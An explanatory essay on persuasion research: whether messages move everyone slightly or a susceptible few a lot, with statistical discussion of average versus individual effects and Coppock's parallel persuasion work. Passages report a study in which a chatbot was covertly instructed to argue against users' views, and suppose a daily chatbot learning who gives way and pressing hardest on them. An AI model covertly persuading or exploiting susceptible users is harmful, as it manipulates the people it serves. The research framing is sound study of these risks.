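# Whether persuasion affects everyone alike or mainly a susceptible few

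## Two pictures of who gets persuaded

Political scientists, psychologists and marketing researchers study persuasion, or how messages such as advertisements, newspaper columns and conversations change what people believe and do. They mostly run experiments in which they show a message to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups afterwards. More and more of the messages now come from chatbots, which can write a new argument for each reader. In both the older and the newer work, researchers ask whether persuasion moves nearly everyone a little or a few people a lot.

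There is evidence for both answers. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, concludes from many American survey experiments that the same argument moves politically opposed groups in the same direction and by similar small amounts. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) reach a very different conclusion, stated in their title, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (LLMs, or large language models, are the programs behind chatbots). Clinicians and journalists have also described a small number of chatbot users whose fixed false beliefs arose or worsened over long conversations.

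The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because the claim that persuasion affects everyone alike is largely about groups, while the claim that it mainly affects a susceptible few is about individuals. Democrats and Republicans can shift by the same amount on average even if only a handful of people in each party change their views.

### The terms

A *persuasion effect* is the difference between what a person believes or does after a message and what the same person would have believed or done without it. Suppose a woman reads a leaflet about a proposed tram line and then rates her support at 60 out of 100. If she would have said 57 without the leaflet, the effect is 3 points. A week of late buses may also have raised her support, but that increase would have happened without the leaflet, so it is not part of the effect.

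Those 3 points are an *individual effect*, the persuasion effect on one person. Nobody can observe it directly, because the woman either read the leaflet or did not, and the 57 is a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers can estimate an *average effect*, the mean persuasion effect over everyone in a study. If a coin toss decides which households in a town get the leaflet, and support afterwards averages 54 among those who got it and 52 among the rest, the estimated average effect is 2 points. The comparison is valid because the coin toss makes the two sets of households alike in everything else, apart from chance differences.

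A *subgroup effect* is the average effect among people who share a measured trait, such as the town's car owners or its residents over 65. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for people who run experiments, calls this a "conditional average treatment effect", or CATE, and gives the example of asking whether a treatment works differently on average for women and for men. A subgroup effect is still an average, so if car owners moved by 2 points on average, every car owner may have moved by 2, or one in ten may have moved by 20 while the rest didn't move.

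In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly to campaign advertisements. They wrote that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person", but a comparison of groups cannot show that individuals respond alike. They also acknowledged that they had not measured personality and other possible sources of variation.

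*Susceptibility* means how large a person's individual effects tend to be across many messages. Someone who buys whatever the assistant recommends in every shop is highly susceptible. Susceptibility is separate from what a person already believes. If a resident rates the tram line at 95 before any leaflet arrives, she strongly supports it, but we can't tell from her rating alone how easily she changes her mind.

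Targeting the people least likely to act on their own can be a mistake, because they aren't necessarily the easiest to persuade. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) studies reminders meant to get students to file for financial aid. The students least likely to file on their own may ignore reminders too, so the paper uses experimental data to estimate whose behavior a reminder changes.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when a small share of people accounts for much of the total. Most of a bar's customers, for example, have a drink or two, while a few regulars may buy a large part of what it sells. Persuasion effects could have a heavy tail because a few people are very susceptible, or because a few people hear the message five hundred times and everybody else hears it once.

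Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much answers vary in a population. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. Coppock puts the usual "small" effect of an opinion column or a video advertisement at about 0.1 SD.

### Four parts of an effect

A simple model helps to keep the possibilities apart. Write the effect of message *m* on person *i* as a sum:

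effect(*i*, *m*) = μ + a(*i*) + b(*m*) + c(*i*, *m*)

Here μ is the overall mean, the effect of a typical message on a typical person. The person part, a(*i*), is how much more or less than the mean this person moves regardless of the message, and it represents susceptibility in the model. The message part, b(*m*), is how much better or worse than the mean this message works regardless of who reads it. The pairing part, c(*i*, *m*), is the effect, positive or negative, that this message has on this particular person beyond the other three parts. The last three parts each average to zero, so they can all be large even when μ is small.

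Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, found that real campaign messages have minimal effects on average, but that one message may be many times as effective as another with the same goal. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that the differences between alternative forms of a message are rather small and highly variable. These findings are compatible because a message can be many times as effective as another and still have a small effect, and because a general choice of form can be a poor guide to which particular message will do well. Hewitt likewise could not reliably distinguish strong messages from weak ones using any of the theories he tested.

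The pairing part is harder to measure because a single response mixes it with noise. Someone who rates one argument highly may have found that it suited them, or they may have clicked carelessly. In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023) had 3,131 judges each rate six arguments from a pool by 597 writers, answering three questions about each. With three answers for every pairing of writer and judge, their statistical model could include separate terms for the writer, the judge and the pairing. But the ratings measured how persuasive an argument seemed, and a generous judge may call every argument strong without changing their mind. A large judge term in such data would therefore not show that some judges are more susceptible to persuasion.

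### Tailoring and selection of recipients

A persuader can use knowledge about the audience in two ways. *Tailoring* changes the message to fit the recipient. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a broad definition of tailoring: "any of a number of methods for creating communications individualized for their receivers". Tailoring that relies on personal data is usually called microtargeting. *Selection of recipients* keeps the message the same and chooses whom to address, or whom to press hardest.

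The table below gives made-up effects, in standard deviations, of two messages on two readers. In both cases, the four effects average 0.10 SD.

| Reader | Case 1, message A | Case 1, message B | Case 2, message A | Case 2, message B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In case 1, Ben is far more susceptible than Ana, message B is slightly better than message A, and the pairing of reader and message has no effect of its own. Tailoring gains nothing, because B is the best choice for both readers. Selection gains a good deal, because B moves Ben by 0.19 SD but moves the two readers by only 0.11 SD on average. In case 2, the readers are equally susceptible, and the effects differ only because of the pairing. Giving each reader the right message raises the average effect from 0.10 to 0.18 SD. Choosing one reader to receive both messages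 gains nothing, because each reader averages 0.10 SD across the two.

The same point holds in general. The best that tailoring can achieve over sending everyone the single best message is

average over *i* of [ max over *m* of ( b(*m*) + c(*i*, *m*) ) ] − max over *m* of b(*m*)

and a(*i*) appears nowhere in it. A person's susceptibility raises or lowers the effect of every message equally, so it has no bearing on which message to send. Selection of recipients works the other way round. Over many messages the pairing part averages out, and the only thing left that distinguishes one recipient from another is a(*i*). (A persuader with just one message could also look for the people whom it happens to suit, but that is matching again, approached from the other end.)

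Tailoring messages to individuals may not help even when the pairing part is large. Suppose a susceptible person responds twice as strongly as others to every message. The gap between a strong message and a weak one is then twice as wide for her, and this difference appears in c(*i*, *m*). But the strong message is still the best one to send to everybody.

Weak gains from tailoring therefore do not show that everyone is equally susceptible. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* compared messages that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written to fit readers' actual traits with messages fitted to the wrong traits and with the best untargeted message. Accurate targeting showed no advantage over the untargeted message. This is evidence that the usable pairing part is small, at least for those traits and issues. The person part could still be large, because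 random assignment gives each condition about the same mix of readers who are easy and hard to persuade.

Positive results on tailoring also don't show whether some people are easier to persuade than others. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people used an 11-point scale to choose between an iPhone advertisement written for outgoing people and one written for reserved people. More extraverted participants leaned towards the outgoing version. But the scale records only a preference between the two advertisements, so someone swayed by all advertising could give the same answer as someone swayed by none.

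The closest thing to a direct estimate of the person part comes from marketing. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, studied a Middle Eastern telecommunications company that sent promotional text messages to about 580,000 customers over 96 weeks. The company ran 140 campaigns and randomly withheld each offer from some eligible customers. The average customer took part in 28 of these experiments, sometimes receiving the offer and sometimes not, so the data allow a noisy estimate of each person's stable responsiveness. The paper's model is nearly the one above, with each effect the sum of a mean, a customer part, a campaign part and a week part.

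By their measure, about 61% of the variation in effects came from lasting differences between customers that recorded behavior didn't explain. Another 30% came from customers' recorded usage and past exposure, and about 6% from the design of the campaign. Uncertainty in the individual estimates may inflate the 61% figure, as they point out, so their test on held-back data is stronger evidence. In that test, contacting only the customers with a positive predicted effect cut the share contacted from about 80% to 49% and raised revenue by 1.1% over the company's own policy. Picking the same number of customers at random raised it by 0.2%.

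So choosing whom to target can help even where message design matters little. It is hard to say how far this carries over to beliefs, because the outcome was spending on phone credit, and some customers may respond to every discount simply because they watch for discounts. The model also has no term for how particular customers respond to particular campaigns, so the study could not have detected such an effect even if it were large.

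### Two populations with one average

Two hypothetical towns, each with 10,000 people, receive the same message. In the first, everyone moves by 0.05 SD. In the second, 1% move by 5 SD and the rest do not move. The average effect is 0.05 SD in both towns (in the second, 0.01 × 5 = 0.05), so an experiment that reports only the average would give the same result for each. If the movers in the second town are spread evenly across parties and age groups, the average effect within each of those groups is also 0.05 SD.

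If real harm starts when a message shifts someone by a full standard deviation, the first town has no victims and the second has 100. In a close referendum, however, the message changes more votes in the first town. If opinion follows a bell curve centered on the dividing line between yes and no, a shift of 0.05 SD carries about 200 people across the line in the first town. In the second, only about 50 votes change, because roughly half of the 100 movers were already on the side the message favors.

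The second town is an extreme case that an ordinary survey could not record. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a move of 5 SD would be 125 points. A milder version, with 2.5% of people moving by 50 points, fits on the scale and gives the same average. Other harms, such as losing all one's savings or spending months in a delusion, have no such upper limit, and an opinion scale would register little of them.

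### Why a daily chatbot raises the stakes

An advertiser usually knows little about any one viewer and rarely learns how that viewer reacted. A chatbot that remembers its user and talks with them every day can learn which arguments suit them, which tailoring requires, and how readily they give way, which selection requires. Learning how readily someone gives way may not require a personality profile. In the study by Ebbes and colleagues, the phone company supplied no demographic data, yet about 83% of the expected gain from better targeting came from responsiveness that only customers' past reactions revealed. Beliefs are harder to observe than purchases, but a daily conversation offers many more chances to observe them.

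If everyone is about equally susceptible, such a record is of little use for choosing whom to target, and the main danger is a slight shift in a very large number of people. If a few people are far more susceptible than the rest, a system that adjusts to whatever gets a response could press hardest on those least able to resist, even if no one planned it.

The effect of persuasion does not grow in proportion to the number of days of contact. The phone customers responded less as they received more offers, and they needed more than eight weeks without one to nearly regain their original responsiveness. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot was covertly instructed to argue against its users' views on universal basic income. It moved those views by 0.034 SD over eight weeks, while a single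 open conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36 SD. The paper's explanation is that persuasive conversations seldom come up naturally. But 0.034 SD is also an average, and it could mean that 1% of users moved by 3.4 SD or that all of them moved slightly.

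## What a randomized experiment can reveal about individual differences

A larger version of the eight-week chatbot experiment would not show whether a few users changed a lot or all of them changed slightly, because researchers never see the same participant's answer both with and without the message. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Kallus proves in *What's the Harm?* (2022) that, except in a few special cases, even unlimited data would not reveal how many people a change had harmed.

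### Why a trial can still measure the average

Suppose four people would rate a policy at 30, 50, 60 and 80 if they saw no message. The table shows two ways the same message might affect them.

| Rating without the message | Case 1: rating with it | Case 1: effect | Case 2: rating with it | Case 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | +10 | 90 | +60 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | −10 |
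| 80 | 90 | +10 | 40 | −40 |
| **Average: 55** | **60** | **+5** | **60** | **+5** |

In both cases the average effect is 5 points, which is also the difference between the two average ratings. The average effect always equals this difference, so researchers can estimate one average from some people and the other from different people. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of everyone in the study. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016) prove in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* that the difference between the group averages, averaged over all possible random assignments, equals the true average effect.

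The same isn't true of the spread of the effects. The ratings with the message are the same four numbers in both cases (40, 50, 60 and 90), but they belong to different people. In case 1 nobody moves by more than 10 points, while in case 2 one person moves by 60 and another moves 40 points in the opposite direction. A trial produces a list of ratings from each group but no record of how to pair them, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

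Measuring the same person before and after a message doesn't isolate the message's effect on that person. The first answer may influence the second, which *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) calls an order effect. The change also includes the effects of everything else that happened in between. In a drug trial, a patient's improvement combines the drug's effect with the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards normal (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020, *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*). Similarly, a survey participant whose answer moves by 30 points may have clicked carelessly the first time.

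Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers often assume, without noticing, that an effect is the same for everyone. One doctor who consulted them expected a drug to raise survival among coronavirus patients by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so the doctor was expecting something like a full benefit for a quarter of the patients and none for the rest.

### Variation between groups and within them

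The variance of individual effects (the square of their standard deviation) splits into two parts:

Var(effect) = variance of the subgroup effects + average variance of effects inside the subgroups

Ding and colleagues call the variation in effects that measured traits explain "systematic" and the remainder "idiosyncratic". A trial that records people's party can estimate the systematic variation between parties, because each party's effect is an average. It can't determine the idiosyncratic variation within each party, because it never observes the same person both with and without the message. The total variation is therefore unknown too, so Ding and colleagues can only put limits on the systematic share.

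Effects can vary far more within groups than between them. Coppock gives the example of a message that moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, a gap that a big enough experiment would detect but that would rarely matter politically. Suppose these effects are changes in the percentage who say yes to a policy, the parties are equally large, and the message changes nobody from yes to no. Then it changes 3% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans from no to yes, an effect of 100 points on each of those people, and has no effect on anyone else. The variance between the parties is 1 squared point, and the average variance within them is about 383. Party therefore accounts for roughly 0.25% of the variation in effects, and the total variation would be about the same if both parties had moved by exactly 4 points.

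Another possible reading of a yes/no answer is that each person has some probability of saying yes on a given day, and the message raises everyone's probability by 4 points. Data with only one answer per person fit this reading just as well. Equal subgroup effects are evidence that party doesn't predict who is persuaded, but they are consistent with both readings.

Researchers can divide the sample into smaller groups, by age, education and personality as well as party. That shifts variance from the second part to the first, but only to the extent that those traits track susceptibility. Coppock notes that a trait that does track it may only be a marker for some unmeasured cause.

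### Bounds for a yes/no question

For a yes/no question, a trial can at least put bounds on how many people changed their minds. Suppose 40% support a policy without the message and 45% with it. Everyone belongs to one of four types: those who would say yes either way, those who would say no either way, those won over (yes only with the message), and those lost (yes only without it). The share won over must exceed the share lost by 5 percentage points. Only people who would have said yes without the message can be lost, so the share lost is between 0% and 40%, and the share won over is between 5% and 45%.

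| Type of person, per 100 people | Fewest changes of mind | Most changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Yes either way | 40 | 0 |
| No either way | 55 | 15 |
| Won over | 5 | 45 |
| Lost | 0 | 40 |

Support is 40% without the message and 45% with it in both columns, so the trial's results would look the same for either, even though 85 people in 100 change their minds in the right-hand column. Kallus gives general limits on the share of people a change harms. That share is at least the net fall in good outcomes, or zero if there was no fall. It is at most the share with a good outcome before the change or the share with a bad outcome after it, whichever is smaller.

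Measured traits narrow the range. Suppose half the sample opposed the policy in a survey a month earlier. In this half, the message raises support from 5% to 10%, and in the other half from 75% to 80%. Overall support still rises from 40% to 45%. Among the earlier opponents, the message can turn at most 5% against the policy, since only 5% would have supported it without the message. Among the others it can turn at most 20% against it, since only 20% say no after seeing the message. Averaged over the two halves, at most 12.5% are lost and at most 17.5% are won over. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that two well-chosen groups are enough to reach the tightest upper limit on losses that the measured traits allow. Here, those are the people who mostly say yes and the people who mostly say no, so a single question about earlier opinion may account for most of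 the narrowing.

An analyst who assumes that the message drives nobody away can conclude that the figure is 5%. This assumption is often plausible for a mild argument. A trial could disprove it by finding a group that moves away from the message on average, but it couldn't confirm it, because a group can move toward the message on average even if some of its members move away.

The lower limit rules out the most extreme version of the idea that persuasion affects only a susceptible few. A net gain of 5 percentage points requires that at least 5% of people changed their answer. On a 100-point scale, nobody can move by more than 100 points, so an average effect of 2.5 points requires that at least 2.5% of people moved. If only one person in 10,000 were susceptible, that could not produce the small average effects that persuasion experiments usually find. Such rare people could still exist in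 the same population, but they would add almost nothing to the average.

### Comparing the spread of answers

With a rating scale, researchers can also compare how widely the answers vary in the two groups. Each person's answer with the message equals their answer without it plus the effect, so

Var(treated) = Var(control) + Var(effect) + 2 Cov(control outcome, effect)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if people who already favor the policy move further towards it, and negative if its opponents do. If the effect is the same for everyone, the last two terms are zero and the whole distribution shifts without changing width. A true difference in spread therefore shows that effects vary. But according to *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022), a trial cannot measure how much they vary unless the analyst makes an untestable assumption about how the effects depend on the answers people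 would have given without the treatment.

Equal spreads are harder to interpret, because a negative covariance between people's starting views and the effects can cancel the variance of the effects. This can easily arise in persuasion, since people near the top of the scale have little room to rise. For example, a population might have a mean of 50 and an SD of 25 on a 0-to-100 scale, and a message might move 2.5% of people up by 50 points and leave the rest unchanged. The effects then have a variance of about 61. If the people who move have typical starting views, the treated group's SD rises from 25 to 26.2, and a trial with about 3,600 people in each group would probably detect the increase. But people who start above 50 cannot rise by 50 points. If the movers start at 30 on average, the covariance term cancels 50 of the 61, and the treated group's SD is only 25.2, an increase that would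 take around 100,000 people in each group to detect.

Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) show in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* that when outcomes are equally spread in the treatment and control groups, the variance of the individual effects can be anywhere from zero to four times the control group's variance. They call it incorrect to treat a variance ratio near one as a sign that individualized treatment has little to offer. The top of the range is far-fetched for persuasion, because the message would have to turn every supporter into an equally strong opponent and vice versa. Much smaller amounts of hidden variation are quite believable.

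The largest test of this method has been in medicine. Volkmann and colleagues pooled 169 antidepressant trials with 58,687 patients and found that the spread of improvement on the drugs was about 1.01 times the spread on placebo. The average benefit was about 2 points on a standard depression scale, too little to matter clinically, and many psychiatrists have supposed that some patients gain much more. The near-equal spreads are consistent with a benefit that is almost the same for everyone. In their simulations, large differences between patients fit the data only if benefits were strongly correlated with how patients would have done on placebo, which Volkmann and colleagues judged unlikely. In one simulated case, the SD was 6.5 points for effects and 7.7 for outcomes on placebo. By the formula above, a correlation of about −0.42 would then make the spreads equal. Whether such a correlation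 is unlikely is a judgment about depression that the trial data don't settle.

Unequal spreads don't by themselves show that people differ in susceptibility. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* lists patients who don't follow the treatment among the possible causes. The equivalent here is readers who skip the message, for whom the effect differs because of exposure rather than susceptibility. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* adds selective dropout and quirks of measurement, and recommends treating a difference in spread as a screening result. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) points out that comparing variances can also miss a change in the shape of the distribution. For yes/no answers, the comparison adds nothing because the percentage saying yes already determines the variance.

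### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Researchers think first of groups such as party and age, but susceptibility may depend on a combination of traits that nobody would guess. Testing many combinations one by one can produce false findings. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 64% if no real differences exist. The groups also become tiny. Imai and Ratkovic (2013), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Randomized Program Evaluation*, reanalyzed a voter-turnout experiment with 193 combinations of visits, calls and letters, one of which had reached only four people. Their algorithm considers all the combinations together and sets differences to zero unless the data strongly support them. Other methods, such as causal forests, repeatedly split the sample into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible.

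An algorithm that searches for differences will find some even in pure noise. To guard against this, researchers can learn the pattern on some participants and test it on others. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) did this in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. A Messenger chatbot asked Facebook users whether they would share true and false posts about COVID-19. The researchers used 4,761 people for learning and 10,531 others for testing. The two treatments that did best in the learning stage were an "accuracy nudge", which asked people to judge whether an unrelated headline was accurate, and a list of Facebook's tips for spotting false news.

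To see whether people differed in which treatment suited them, the researchers used a ranking measure, the rank-weighted average treatment effect. It works as follows:

1. From the learning data, predict for each new participant how much better the nudge would work than the tips.
2. Rank the new participants by that prediction.
3. Take the top 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, and in each case compare the nudge's measured advantage with its advantage when the same number of people get it at random.
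4. Combine these gaps into a weighted sum.

If the ranking doesn't predict who responds more to the nudge, the top-ranked people respond like everyone else and the sum is about zero. In this experiment, the sum was −3.7 percentage points of false sharing, with a standard error of 1.1, so the ranking did pick up real differences in response. At the 30% mark, the gap was 5.7 points. For comparison, giving everyone the nudge reduced false sharing by 2.3 points from a base of about 47%.

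Turning the ranking into a better policy was harder. A rule that chose among four treatments did no better than giving everyone the nudge. A simpler rule that chose only between the nudge and the tips, which the researchers had not preregistered, beat the universal nudge by 1.0 point. It gave the tips to about a fifth of participants, for whom the tips beat the nudge by 6.5 points. Offer-Westort and colleagues think the four-treatment rule may have fitted noise in the learning data.

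In the four-part model, this is evidence for the pairing part, not for differences in susceptibility. A study of susceptibility would rank people by the predicted effect of a message compared with no message, then check whether the ranking held for other messages. Even if the value were near zero, people could still differ widely in ways the measured traits don't predict.

### How many people a study needs

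Even differences in effect between two large, known groups are hard to measure. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With *N* people split evenly between message and no message, and answers with standard deviation σ, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. The difference between the effects in two equal halves of the sample, such as women and men, has a standard error of 4σ/√*N*, because it compares four small groups instead of two large ones. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

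For a typical persuasion effect of 0.1 SD, a study needs about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the sample, one moved by 0.125 SD and the other by 0.075 SD, it needs about 50,000. The smaller study would detect that difference only 10% of the time. When it did, its estimate would on average be more than three times too large, because only an overestimate would be statistically significant. An ordinary study is therefore weak evidence about whether groups respond alike, whether it finds no significant difference between them or a striking one.

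The factor of 16 depends on how large the difference is assumed to be relative to the average effect. If the two are equal, 4 times the sample is enough, and if half the participants account for the whole effect, no extra people are needed. A small group can be easy to detect if its members respond very strongly and researchers know who they are. For example, if 1% of people move by a full SD more than everyone else and a questionnaire identifies them beforehand, a study of about 3,200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

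Rarer people may simply be missing. If 1 person in 10,000 is highly susceptible, the chance that a treated group of 2,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 18%

If 1 person in 10,000 is highly susceptible, about four in five experiments with 2,000 treated people would show the message to no such person. If one were treated and moved across the entire 100-point scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.05 points, while the standard error of the comparison with the control group would be about 0.8. Their own rating would not identify them either, because a rating of 100 looks the same whether or not the message caused it. Even if researchers could recognize every such case, finding none among 2,000 treated people would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1 in 670. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 10,000 highly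 susceptible users.

### Who takes part

These calculations assume that susceptible people are as likely as anyone else to join and finish a study. In the evaluation stage of the Kenya and Nigeria experiment, 27,758 people started a conversation with the chatbot, 20,174 were eligible and agreed to take part, 11,567 stayed long enough to receive a treatment, and 10,531 supplied the data. They were younger and better educated than the two countries' populations. Offer-Westort and colleagues say they can't tell how people who clicked on their advertisements differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

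Random assignment keeps the comparison among participants fair, but it doesn't make them typical. Gelman and colleagues conclude that a treatment's average effect depends on whose effects are averaged, so it is not a fixed property of the treatment. If highly susceptible people are half as likely as others to join, their share of the sample falls from 18% to about 10%. That seems plausible for people in a mental health crisis, who may not sign up for a survey and whom researchers may have good reason to exclude. The bias could also run the other way, since people who respond to an advertisement for a study may respond more readily to messages in general.

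### Designs that could find a susceptible few

Repeated experiments on the same people address the pairing problem most directly. Researchers can take 40 unrelated issues, show each participant messages on a random 20 of them, and ask for opinions on all 40. Using a different issue each time limits order effects. If a person's answers vary with an SD of 25 points from issue to issue, the estimate of their average effect has a standard error of about 8 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish someone who moves by 5 points from someone who moves by 2, but a person who typically moved by 30 would stand out. To separate lasting susceptibility from luck, researchers could then check whether a person's response to half of the messages predicts their response to the other half. The phone company's 140 campaigns worked similarly. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*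 also recommends repeated measurements, with statistical models that separate lasting differences between people from each person's ordinary fluctuation.

Researchers can include more of the rare susceptible people by recruiting an enriched sample, which repetition alone won't do. They select people who seem likely to be susceptible, such as heavy chatbot users or people with a history of delusions. If screening raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a treated group of 2,000 will contain about 20 susceptible people. But the researchers must guess the right trait in advance, and they can't apply the average effect to the general population unless they know how common such people are and how the screening selected them.

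The remaining option is to run a very large trial and count a rare event instead of averaging opinions. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 would have a psychiatric crisis in a given year anyway, and a certain style of chatbot raises that to 6. With a million users in each group, there would be about 500 crises in one and 600 in the other, a gap of three standard errors. With 2,000 in each group, there would be about one crisis in each. Nobody could ethically expose people to a style they believed to be harmful, but a company could introduce a safeguard for a random group of users and compare the number of crises with and without it. By the bounds above, a net reduction of 1 in 10,000 would mean that the safeguard had protected at least that share of users, though the company could not tell which ones.

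## Experiments comparing parties and demographic groups

An experiment can estimate the average effect in any group that researchers can identify, though it can't reveal how widely individual effects vary. Political scientists have made these group estimates mostly to settle an argument about partisans. Theories of motivated reasoning hold that people interpret new information in favor of the conclusions they prefer. Some of these theories predict *backlash*, in which an argument for a policy makes its opponents dislike it even more.

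### The parallel persuasion hypothesis

Coppock proposes instead that persuasion happens "in parallel". He pictures each group as a line on a graph, with support for a policy rising as people see more information in its favor. The lines are at different heights because the groups disagree, but they have the same slope because information moves each group by the same amount.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock doesn't defend this form. One sound experiment that finds a larger effect in one group than in another disproves it, and he says that a few of his own experiments do find this. The weak form is only that backlash doesn't occur, meaning that no message moves one group toward its conclusion and another group away from it. Coppock's working claim, which lies between the two, is that groups move in the same direction by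 similar amounts and that the differences rarely matter politically.

His evidence comes from 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, free trade and immigration. Some are his own, and others repeat or reanalyze other researchers' work. He found no backlash in any of them. He also cites Porter and Wood, who found no backlash in randomized tests of more than fifty corrections of false claims.

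Coppock also looks at how subgroup effects correlate across experiments, to see whether the messages that work best on one group also work best on another. A high correlation is limited evidence for parallel persuasion. In the four-part model, it means that the same messages are strong for both groups, but one group could still be more susceptible. For example, if three messages move Democrats by 1, 2 and 3 points and Republicans by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, yet every message moves Republicans twice as far. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because sampling error alone can produce one.

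### The flat-tax experiment

Coppock introduces the hypothesis with an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. The treatment group read a 1,000-word *Wall Street Journal* column in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator hoping to become president, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. The control group read no column. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor), and again ten days later. The participants were 860 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers.

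The table gives the effects in scale points, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column is the Republican effect minus the Democratic one.

| Sample and time | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, at once | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.25) |
| Online workers, after 10 days | 0.91 (0.22) | 0.32 (0.15) | 0.59 (0.27) |
| Policy professionals, at once | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.32) |
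| Policy professionals, after 10 days | 0.18 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.32) |

All eight effects are positive, as the weak form predicts, although three of the four among policy professionals are too small to distinguish from zero. The strong form fails among the online workers, where Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. If the parties had responded alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Ten days later both effects had shrunk but the gap was the same size, so the Republican effect was nearly three times the Democratic one.

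Such differences are too large by Coppock's own standard to be "mild", as he calls them. The standard deviation of answers on a 1-to-7 scale can't be more than 3 points, so the column moved Republican workers by at least 0.38 SD and Democratic workers by at least 0.18 SD. The gap between them is at least 0.2 SD, twice what he considers a typical effect for a whole message. Both groups moved "in the same direction", but not "by about the same amount". The data from the policy professionals can't settle the matter, because they fit anything from a somewhat larger effect among Democrats to a much larger one among Republicans.

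### How a survey scale can create a gap

*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is a written discussion of Coppock's book by the political scientists Diana Mutz, John Sides, Eunji Kim, Andrew Little and Jamie Druckman. Coppock organized the discussion but did not take part, so his answers have to come from the book.

Discussing gaps like the one among the online workers, Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel when information moves one party two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding one party back. He added that it matters which party moves further, because the same message can bring the parties closer together or drive them apart.

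Coppock responds that equal changes of opinion can appear as unequal changes on a survey scale. Suppose that opinion in each party follows a bell curve, that people say yes to a policy if their opinion is above some threshold, and that a message raises everyone's opinion by 0.2 SD. In a party where 50% said yes beforehand, support rises by 8 percentage points. Where 10% said yes, it rises by only 4, because fewer people were just below the threshold.

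Which group changed more can also depend on how the change is measured. In Pew Research Center polls, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans between 2001 and 2019. Relative to 2001 levels, however, it rose by 65% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans. Coppock concludes that it isn't obvious which increase is bigger.

This is a fair point, but it makes the strong form very hard to test, because some choice of scale could make almost any two shifts in the same direction equal. The weak form is less vulnerable to this problem. Changing the scale can change the size of a shift, but if a whole group's answers move up, no scale that keeps the answers in order can make them move down.

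The scale may explain part of the flat-tax gap. Democrats initially liked the idea less, so more of them may have been at the bottom of the scale, where a slightly softer view is still recorded as "strongly oppose". If that were the main reason, the effects should be more lopsided among the policy professionals, where the parties started about 2.5 points apart, than among the online workers, where they started a little over 1 point apart. The effects were slightly less lopsided among the professionals, but the estimates for that group are too noisy for this to be strong evidence.

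### Group cues and unequal exposure

Coppock's hypothesis covers facts and arguments but not *group cues*, messages about which groups hold which positions. He accepts that these cues, the clearest known exception to the pattern he proposes, can push people in opposite directions. For example, when Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats.

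Real messages often contain both arguments and cues. The flat-tax column identified its author, Paul, as a Republican, which could account for some of the gap between the parties. Coppock thinks the cue mattered little, because Paul was mainly distinguishing his plan from those of other Republicans.

In *Conversation Among Critics*, Kim objected that most persuasive messages in today's media contain group cues, and Sides asked what share of politics is left once they are excluded. Druckman replied that arguments still have some effect when cues are present. In Little's view, a cue would lose its force once people knew it, but they could always hear new arguments.

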